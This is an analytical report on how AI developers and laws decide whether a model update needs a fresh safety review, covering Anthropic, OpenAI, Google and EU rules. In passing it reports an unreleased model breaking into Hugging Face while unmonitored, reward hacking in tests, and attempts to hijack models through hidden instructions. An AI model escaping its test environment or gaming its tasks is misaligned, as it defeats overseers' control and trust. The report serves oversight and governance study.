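# Who decides whether an AI model update needs a new safety review

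## The decision that comes before a safety review

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, but keep changing the models afterward. They train a model further, give it new tools, loosen a filter or open it to more people. After each change, somebody has to decide whether the earlier test results still apply to the model in use, and for most changes the company itself decides.

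On 6 August 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, made such a change, which its *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes. Free users got a new default model. Paying subscribers got a revised GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider that sets how much effort the model spends on an answer. OpenAI's coding and office products kept the July version of Sol, so two different models had the same name.

OpenAI ran its tests again. Both updated models exceeded the company's warning level on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge that might help a novice make a known biological weapon. Neither exceeded it on either of the two tests related to designing new pathogens. OpenAI concluded that the new versions should have the same risk ratings as the July ones, and kept the same safeguards. In everyday safety tests, the new Sol matched the model it replaced on most kinds of forbidden content, but it did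 worse on gore and sexual material, and significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm in trials with real users, so it released the model and promised to keep monitoring it.

All of this may have been right, but OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and drew the conclusion. It also chose the earlier versions it used as baselines, GPT-5.5 Instant for everyday safety and the July GPT-5.6 for the risk ratings. This raises the questions of whether the last safety assessment still holds and who decides that.

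### What a review contains

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. By December 2025, twelve developers had published a safety framework, a policy on testing for severe risks and acting on the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve. Nine of the frameworks had provisions on when or how often to test.

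A full safety review is a complete new assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before a decision to deploy it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates the scale. OpenAI tested how Astra handles harmful requests and treats users under 18. It tried to break the model's refusals with adversarial prompts and to hijack it with instructions hidden in material it reads. The company replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding jobs to see whether Astra stays within its authorised tasks. It also examined whether people can still catch misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and found that this had become harder than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity.

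Developers report such tests in a document called a system card, usually at release, and may revise it later. OpenAI made six entries in the Astra card's change log in the card's first month, including a correction to health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. Of the eight latest documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page in November 2026, four were addenda or updates to earlier cards.

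Developers cannot repeat the whole Astra exercise for every small adjustment, so they also use light-touch evaluation, a short and mostly automated set of tests, to decide whether an adjustment needs a full review.

### Kinds of update

In this report, a model update is any change to a model after its developer has assessed it. The clearest kind is further training, which changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. For example, the developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 as an incremental improvement on Claude Opus 4.

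Distillation trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, to keep most of the ability at a lower price. The result is a new set of weights with no test record of its own, and a smaller model is not necessarily safer. GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest GPT-5.6 model, is the sort of model distillation produces, though OpenAI may have made it another way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives Luna the same High rating for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risk as the flagship.

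Other updates don't change the weights. Some change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that had begun to flatter users, and also rewrote the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. Prompts are easy to change, but they affect a model's output less than further training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). New tools can matter more, since they can let a model act in the world as well as write. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, and documented them in an appendix to the existing Astra card.

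A developer can also let the same model use more computation on each answer. GPT-5's "pro" setting did this by running computation in parallel. OpenAI judged the safety results for the ordinary setting to be "strong proxies" for the pro setting and did not rerun those tests. But *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) points out that OpenAI did test the pro setting separately on biology. OpenAI explained that extra computation can raise scores and that the model was already close to the High threshold in biology. It therefore treated the same change as insignificant for one set of risks and worth checking for another. That seems correct, and it means that the type of an update is not enough to determine whether the update is significant.

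A developer can loosen the safeguards around a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos is the same model with looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, the company has also loosened Claude Fable's restrictions, so it will now look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user.

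Wider access changes who can try to misuse a model. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026). Six weeks later, free users had a version of it. Anthropic had also expanded the programmes through which organisations apply for Mythos by the time it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

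The last kind involves no release. A company may come to rely more heavily on a model in its own research, with fewer people checking the work. Outsiders can't see this, though it may carry the larger danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that misaligned models, meaning models with aims or habits their developer did not intend, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment test before its staff could use the model, and it paused internal work that did not meet its new security rules.

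Real updates combine these kinds of change. The August update to GPT-5.6 introduced new models, added adjustable effort and gave more people access, all on the same day. Names don't help much in classifying an update either. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 its "latest model family" in December 2025 but documented it in an *Update to GPT-5 System Card*.

### Three decisions that often pass for one

When people ask whether an update had a safety review, the answer can depend on whether they mean that the developer tested the model again, concluded that the results called for new safeguards, or published something.

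Opus 4.1 is the clearest example of a decision about testing. Anthropic's policy at the time required a comprehensive evaluation only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. According to its *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company found that Opus 4.1 was not, so the policy did not require a new evaluation. Anthropic ran a shorter set of tests anyway and chose to publish the results, which is how outsiders know about them. Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of requests that broke the rules, compared with 97.27% for its predecessor, but it did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, in which a model games a task instead of solving it.

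After retesting a model, the developer still has to decide whether to change its safeguards. OpenAI changed nothing after retesting GPT-5.6 in August, but added several layers of protection after testing Astra. The rule behind such decisions may be hard to see from outside. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, described the process for Mythos 5.2 as "the numbers go up, then Anthropic decides if this crosses a new threshold." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision on biological weapons but disagreed on the automation of AI research. Even where he agreed, he wanted to know how much higher the number would have had to be to change the decision.

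A system card may appear weeks after the update it covers, or not at all. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to make it respond better to people in distress, and published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 27 October. When it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the accompanying card covered only Thinking. There is a reasonable defence of this, since Pro is probably the same model with more computation per answer, and anyone can approximate it by asking the ordinary model many times and picking the best reply. Mahajan and his co-author accepted most of this defence after readers pointed it out, but maintained their complaint. They could find no public sign that OpenAI had tested Pro for safety, and were willing to bet that it had not tested Pro as thoroughly as Thinking. They could not know, because outsiders cannot tell an untested model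 from one whose test results were not published.

The decision whether to test matters most of the three, because without new results a developer has little reason to change its safeguards and little to publish.

### The same decision in environmental law

Environmental law has dealt with a similar decision for decades. The company or public body that wants to carry out a project, such as opening a quarry or widening a motorway, is the project's proponent. Many legal systems require an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of the project's effects on its surroundings, before a public authority may approve a project likely to do significant harm. An EIA can be slow and expensive, so it would be unreasonable to require one for every small project, such as a garden shed.

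The authority therefore first decides whether the project needs a full assessment, a step called screening. Typically the proponent describes the project and supplies some evidence about its likely effects, and the authority weighs its size, its location and the harm it might do. If significant effects look likely, the full assessment goes ahead. Otherwise the authority makes a negative screening decision, and the inquiry may end there. The project can still need other permits, but nobody has to study its effects in depth.

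These decisions resemble decisions about model updates in two ways. First, whoever gains from a finding of insignificance often makes that finding or supplies the evidence for it. The quarry company pays the consultants who count the bats. The roads agency may both propose a project and decide whether it needs a review, much like an AI developer classifying its own update. Second, a decision that no review is needed is hard to check afterwards, because the study that might have proved it wrong is never done. If a developer skips a round of biological testing, it has no results from that round that could show the model has become more dangerous, even if it has.

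The decision is easier for AI in some ways. A developer can test an updated model before releasing it, whereas an authority must predict the effects of a quarry that does not exist yet. But a developer may have another update to assess the following month, and an authority that approves a quarry does not normally have to consider a revised version so soon.

### Two ways of getting it wrong

Screening can fail by sending a harmless change to full review or by letting a dangerous one skip it. A needless review takes up staff time and computing power, and it delays the update, which can itself do harm. OpenAI's October 2025 update cut the share of unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%, according to OpenAI's addendum, so each week of extra review would have kept the worse model in service for another week. The harm from missing a dangerous change varies far more. OpenAI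 could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o once it saw the problem, but withdrawing a model does nothing about a weapon that someone has already built with its help.

It matters who decides because a developer may bear only part of the harm from a dangerous update. Counting everyone's losses, a full review is worth doing when the probability that the update is dangerous and the review would catch it in time exceeds the cost of the review divided by the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the review costs $2 million and the harm would be $10 billion. The review is then worth doing if the probability is above 1 in 5,000. But if the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the review is worth its cost to the developer only above 1 in 500. Between those two probabilities, a developer that calculates honestly but counts only its own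 losses will skip a review that everyone else would want.

Experience may not teach a developer which updates need a safety review. An unnecessary review leaves a bill and results showing little change, while a missed danger leaves no record until somebody is hurt, and perhaps not even then, if nobody traces the harm back to the update. A developer looking over its past decisions will therefore see many reviews that turned up nothing and few of the dangers it missed, and will be inclined to review less.

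## What developers' own rules say

A developer that expects to become less vigilant can commit itself to rules in advance, most naturally in its safety framework. How strictly a framework binds the developer depends on its trigger, the condition that requires a new assessment or report, and its baseline, the earlier version against which the developer measures a change. It also depends on who in the company decides whether an update has met the trigger, and whether anyone outside can check that decision.

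Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published rules for models that change after their first assessment. Anthropic's rules initially used numerical thresholds but now rely mostly on the company's judgement, so they show what a developer gains and loses by moving from one to the other.

### Anthropic's numerical triggers

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment is only useful if the company notices in time that a model is getting close to that level, so Anthropic also committed to testing every three months.

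Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a more developed form of the numerical approach. In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic checked whether a model was "notably more capable", the standard that Claude Opus 4.1 did not meet. A model met this standard if it did better on automated tests in dangerous subjects, by a margin equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. (Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the methods quadruples it.) Anthropic counted the improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

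The baseline was the last model that had received a comprehensive assessment, even if Anthropic had released other versions since. Three successive increases by a factor of 1.6 would therefore come to a factor of about 4.1 and meet the trigger, although none would meet it alone. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment of a model that had not met the trigger, but the section on triggers did not allow the officer to waive the assessment for a model that had met it.

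In its first year, the policy had a third number, a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic was supposed to design its tests to show that a model was still a factor of six in scale short of a dangerous level. That buffer would have justified the fourfold trigger, because a model that passed and then grew fourfold should still be short of the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5 at the next test. But Anthropic found that it could not make such predictions with confidence. It dropped the buffer in October 2024, which left the fourfold trigger without that justification.

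In the same month, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out. Its public log of changes to the policy still records the delay (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the extra days let its teams get better at drawing out what the model could do. It then extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". In the policy's own change log, it added that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

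This explanation is plausible. The same review found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or try a question many times and keep the best answer. A weak test every three months may well be less useful than a strong one every six. But Anthropic could have kept the interval and put more people on the work, and a company that misses a deadline and then doubles the interval will attract some suspicion whatever its reasons. The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic judged that all the lapses it found posed minimal risk. I think the episode shows that the rule was precise enough for Anthropic to notice it had broken it.

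### From a number to a determination

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding its thresholds harder to apply. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As a stopgap, it had already promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks after its conclusion about Opus 4.6.

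Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models it has publicly deployed. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of a model it publicly deploys if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The policy does not define "significantly more capable", and it does not use a multiple of effective compute or a number of months of fine-tuning as a trigger.

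Anthropic's obligation when the trigger is met has also changed, from testing the model comprehensively under the 2025 policy to publishing an analysis under the 2026 policy. The analysis will normally draw on tests, though the off-cycle rule does not specify any. Anthropic does commit to including evaluations of each covered model in the regular Risk Reports, but it expects to analyse similar models together, so an incremental update could get a few lines in a report about its whole model family.

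A Risk Report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic then has up to six months to publish the next one. In the worst case, an update released the day after that date could go about seven months before a report had to cover it, though Anthropic often publishes a system card much sooner. The six-month deadline is still a real backstop, unlike the off-cycle rule, because anyone can check the dates to see whether Anthropic has met it.

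The baseline has become easier to change. In 2025 only a comprehensive assessment could reset it. Now a model joins the baseline once Anthropic has publicly analysed the relevant risks in a Risk Report, a system card "or other public artifact", and the policy sets no minimum standard for the analysis. Claude Opus 4.1 had only the shorter tests, so it would not have become the new baseline under the policy of the time, but a similar model with a similar system card might under the present wording. A developer that published a brief analysis of every small step would be more open than one that published nothing, but its next model would always be compared with a recent, slightly weaker predecessor.

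A separate rule covers models that Anthropic uses only inside the company. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. For its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic treats any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research as meeting this threshold. The rule matters because outsiders would not otherwise know that the model existed. But the 30 days run from the determination, which has no deadline. Anthropic could start using a powerful model in January, make the determination in May, and still be on time if it published in June.

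### Who decides at Anthropic, and who checks

Anthropic does not name the person who decides whether a model is significantly more capable. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so presumably the officer decides. The officer also approves the relevant development and deployment decisions and, with the chief executive, each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second oversight body, receive the report after it is approved. Their approval is required only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

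Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy about once a year. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check that a Risk Report came out within six months, or that an analysis of an internal model appeared within 30 days of the determination. The reviewer would not assess whether Anthropic was right to consider a new model only slightly better than the last. There may not even be a record of that decision, since the policy does not require Anthropic to write down a decision that a model fell short of the trigger.

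Anthropic must get a fuller outside review, covering its reasoning as well as its procedure, when a Risk Report meets two conditions: it covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and its public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Since April 2026 the Trust can also ask for such a review and must approve the choice of reviewer. All of these requirements apply to Risk Reports, and Anthropic has made no similar promise about off-cycle analyses or the decision not to write one.

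Anthropic's employees may be the better check. At least 200 of them receive each Risk Report unredacted, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. Engineers who have seen the scores are well placed to object if the company plays down a large jump. But many employees own shares, and they would be contradicting the people they work for, so I would not rely on this check too heavily.

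Anthropic seems to think that developers should not make the final decision. In its recommendations for the industry, it suggests that third parties should probably decide which developers have to provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough. It also says that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so developers would not have to write a new one for each release. That would save them a lot of unnecessary work, but someone would still have to decide when a new release fell outside the category.

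### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under OpenAI's current main framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the trigger is a forecast of a model's capabilities, not the number of months elapsed. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a report on its safeguards. There are two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

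OpenAI's examples of deployments that qualify include every frontier model it plans to release externally and any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only staff will use it. A change in how people can use an existing model qualifies if it is large enough to make the earlier reports inapplicable, such as when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model, releases its weights or adds significant features. Incremental updates and distilled models qualify if they have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

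The last example has a problem, because a developer usually learns that an increase is unexpectedly large by testing for it. A footnote makes the problem worse. If OpenAI has found that a model does not reach High, versions distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. OpenAI would need some evidence to believe that. In its defence, developers run general benchmarks on almost everything they train, and a big improvement would tend to show up there. I find this fairly convincing for general-purpose training, but much less so for fine-tuning on a narrow subject, which could improve a model's virology without improving its mathematics much.

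The exemption matters less than it did in 2025, since OpenAI now rates its main models High or above in biology and cybersecurity. But the general rule applies when a model reaches a threshold that OpenAI has not yet dealt with, and the higher ratings leave fewer thresholds to reach. If a model is already High in biology, with safeguards to match, an update could make it considerably better at biology without bringing it near Critical. Read literally, the general rule would not cover that update unless it fit one of the listed examples. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra has already reached Critical, the highest level. OpenAI has done more than this reading requires. In August 2026, it retested the biological abilities of the revised GPT-5.6 models even though their predecessors were already High.

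Once the framework covers a model, OpenAI uses two steps that resemble screening. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders. If no result exceeds its preset score, the group may decide that nothing more is needed. Otherwise it can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert testers, outside evaluators or laboratory experiments.

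The Safety Advisory Group also decides doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The group only recommends what to do about a deployment. The leadership decides, if necessary without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it considers that a deployment warrants it and they are available. A decision that the framework doesn't cover an update does not have to go to anyone outside the company.

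### A second framework, for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. But the newer document has more on what happens after release.

For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must update its Model Report, the record of its risk assessment, when it has reasonable grounds to believe something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting the risks. It would first complete a new risk assessment. OpenAI's examples are further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. This rule is broader than the Preparedness Framework's general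 rule in one useful respect, because an update can undermine the case for accepting a risk without reaching a new threshold.

OpenAI "may from time to time" run light-touch evaluations at appropriate trigger points to find out whether an update is needed. Those points "may include" the release of an updated model. Because both provisions are optional, OpenAI would not break this rule if it released an updated model without running any tests.

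There is a firmer commitment underneath. Every six months, OpenAI determines whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in three cases, which it takes from the EU code:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than another, in a sense that the code defines.

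The first exception makes sense if OpenAI has looked for a change, but the tests that would reveal one are optional. The second also looks reasonable, because a report on the coming model will soon be more useful than a new report on the old one. But it depends on a planned release, which may be delayed. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. There is no evidence that OpenAI had relied on this exception while waiting for that model. If it had, the delay, though cautious, would have left the older model in use with an out-of-date report. OpenAI has not written down what should happen in that case.

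Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI documents why it accepts a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions "under which the justification may no longer hold". In effect, the company writes a list of triggers for reconsidering that decision when it knows most about the model. For example, if OpenAI justifies releasing a model on the grounds that it can't browse the web unsupervised, giving it a browser should prompt the company to reconsider. OpenAI does not promise to publish these conditions, so for now only the company can tell when one has been met.

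### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August

In July 2026 one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Soon afterwards OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives these two events as the background to a series of new precautions. The same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

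In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level. No updated version appears to have come out since, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical under the existing framework. It linked to the 2025 announcement of that framework. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

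OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its written rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before entering each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and examines the alerts from internal use.

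A change of stage has a great advantage as a trigger over a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, because it is an event the company can hardly fail to notice. It also covers internal use, which the older frameworks treated lightly. However, it suits new models better than changes to old ones. A retrained version of ChatGPT's default model would presumably pass through the stages itself, but a released model is already at the last stage, so giving it a new tool or loosening one of its filters would not change its stage. The 2025 rule on changed conditions of use would have to cover those changes.

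It is less clear who does the work behind these decisions. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outside evaluators have also begun to work inside the company, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the terms.

### Google's two-part test

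Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, comes closest to a written screening procedure. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google does a "critical capability assessment" to measure how close the model is to levels of ability that could enable severe harm. Checkpoints and versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. For later versions, Google decides whether it needs to repeat the assessment.

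Google does this through what it calls a material capability change assessment, typically after each new round of post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run. Staff look at the version's origin, size, performance on general benchmarks, and the kinds of material it can handle, such as images or sound. They compare it with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment. Like Anthropic's 2025 baseline, that checkpoint remains the baseline until Google does another full assessment, so a series of small improvements should eventually add up to a material one.

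A material improvement requires a new full assessment only if Google also believes the improvement could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. Google may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests to judge this, but it doesn't have to. This second condition means Google need not repeat the whole assessment when a model improves only at something unrelated to those risks, such as writing poetry. It also allows Google to observe a large gain in general ability and decide, without testing the model on biology or hacking, that the gain doesn't matter.

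Google partly compensates by setting "alert thresholds" a little below the dangerous levels, in case a model reaches a dangerous level before the next full assessment. This margin serves the same purpose as Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer, but Google doesn't put a number on it. If progress speeds up and the margin looks too thin, Google may test more often or move the thresholds.

Google's framework is vaguest about who decides. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but Google doesn't name the committee or officer responsible. The same function can let Google skip the critical capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Google also has legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation, and it may consult outsiders, including governments, where it considers this appropriate.

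### Changes that leave the weights alone

The frameworks work best for updates that involve more training. Google's procedure starts when a post-training run ends, so a new tool or a longer thinking time would not trigger it. Anthropic's off-cycle rule concerns a model's capability, and it is unclear whether the same weights with better tools would count as a more capable model. Only OpenAI lists a change in the conditions of use as a reason to reassess a model.

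All three companies partly address this by testing a model under generous conditions the first time. Google tries to give the model the tools and run-time computation that future products are likely to have. OpenAI tests at the highest settings with the best available tools, on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. If a model still falls short of a dangerous level with all these advantages, it shouldn't matter much which of them customers receive later. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly asked whether a model would stay below the thresholds "absent surprising advances" in widely available ways of improving it. How long a test result remains valid depends on how well the company predicted what people would build. OpenAI acknowledges this and treats any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

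Loosened safeguards are harder to cover this way. Anthropic commits either to keep its safeguards consistent with its last Risk Report or to track and report the changes, generally in the next one. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. So if Anthropic relaxes a filter, as it did when it let Claude Fable look for vulnerabilities for any user, the policy allows it to explain the change months later.

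### Judgement or fixed numbers

Since 2023, Anthropic has dropped its numerical triggers, and OpenAI's and Google's current rules on updates set none for capability. One good reason is that a trigger based on training computation will miss improvements that come from elsewhere. By April 2025, OpenAI was already reporting that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. Another is that a fixed interval between reviews can be too long. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 between late June and mid-November 2026, so a six-month rule would not have come due in that time.

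Numerical thresholds set in advance also tend to turn out wrong. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on AI doubling the rate of progress, and the company had to rewrite the definition in April 2026 and again in July. At first it was unclear whether the rule meant overall progress or researchers' productivity. Staff then had to consider whether the threshold would be met if AI kept progress steady only by making up for a slowdown elsewhere, and decided that it wouldn't. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

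I think this example also shows why written definitions and deadlines are useful. Anthropic made the April correction because readers had noticed an ambiguity in a published definition. "Significantly more capable" has no definition, so readers can't point out flaws in it. Likewise, Anthropic could admit in 2024 that its evaluations were three days late because the policy had set a date. Without a deadline, a determination can't be late, and it is very hard for a company to break a standard that exists only in its staff's judgement.

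That would matter less if developers' judgement were reliable, but the Hugging Face break-in suggests it isn't always. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The decision was about monitoring, not a safety review, but it too relied on OpenAI's guess about a model's capabilities to determine how much scrutiny the model needed. OpenAI has since adopted a fixed rule that makes monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on every model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. This requires about 20% more computation.

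The objections to numbers are strongest when a rule relies on them alone. Anthropic's 2025 policy combined a measure of capability, a limit on elapsed time and an officer who could demand more testing at any point, so each part could catch some of what the others missed. The fourfold figure may have been arbitrary and six months is now too long, but the company could have changed those values and kept the structure, including the principle that judgement may add a review but not remove one. A developer's staff will often know that an update is worrying before any formula flags it, and they should be free to act on that. Their belief that an update is harmless deserves less deference, because that conclusion also lets the company release on time.

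No current framework works this way, and none requires the developer to publish a decision that an update needed no further review. The table compares the frameworks' rules with each other and with Anthropic's 2025 policy.

| Framework | Trigger for a new look | Baseline | Who decides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy (replaced) | Gain equivalent to four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning | Last model to have had a comprehensive assessment | Company staff apply the test; Responsible Scaling Officer can order more | None on the preliminary assessment itself |
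| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Public model that Anthropic determines is "significantly more capable"; internal model with significantly greater risks (30 days to publish); Risk Report every three to six months | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | Not named; Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Yearly review of procedure only; fuller review of some Risk Reports |
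| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | "Plausible chance" of reaching a threshold not yet addressed | Existing reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group in doubtful cases; leadership decides on deployment | When OpenAI considers it warranted |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Basis for accepting the risks "materially undermined"; decision every six months, with three exceptions | Last Model Report | OpenAI, with its Irish subsidiary's board overseeing risk for the EU | Optional expert input |
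| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | Material gain in capability that could also undermine the case for accepting the risks | Last checkpoint to have had a critical capability assessment | An unnamed "governance function" | Where Google considers it appropriate |

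## What the law requires when a model changes

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws that cover changes to frontier models, although New York's and Illinois's do not take effect until January 2027. A significant update can require a new safety review before release in the EU, and it requires a published report in the three states. Under all four laws, the developer is the first to decide whether an update is significant.

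### When the EU expects a new review

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what those developers should do about safety and security. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but this is not conclusive proof.

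A company that signs the code commits to a full safety review before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It then explains its conclusions in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that implements this part of the Act.

After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks, a rule that OpenAI repeats in its Frontier Governance Framework. The code's examples of what can undermine the justification include further training, serious incidents, additional tools and more computation per answer. The code therefore covers updates that don't change the model's weights. Most developers' frameworks handle these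 updates poorly. A better testing method that casts doubt on the old results can also be a reason to update the report, even if the model has not changed.

Under the code, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report must finish both the report and a new full review before it makes the change available. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the code the same way. The company does not have to repeat parts of the earlier review that are still appropriate, so a narrow change may need only a limited review.

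Even so, the code suggests allowing at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse most kinds of test. A company that releases a new version every few weeks could save about a month by deciding that an update is immaterial.

The AI Office does not approve updates in advance. It receives the updated report within five business days after the company confirms it. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may delay the report by up to 15 business days, as long as it provides a shorter interim version immediately. An update could therefore be in use before the Office has read the full case for its safety.

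### Tests and deadlines between reviews

A company has to test its updates to find such grounds, so Samwald and colleagues required light-touch evaluations at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life. A company might set those points by elapsed time, training computation, stage of development, user access, computation per answer or the tools available to the model. It must describe and justify them in its safety framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted. If the results are worrying, the company must widen its assessment or carry out a full one.

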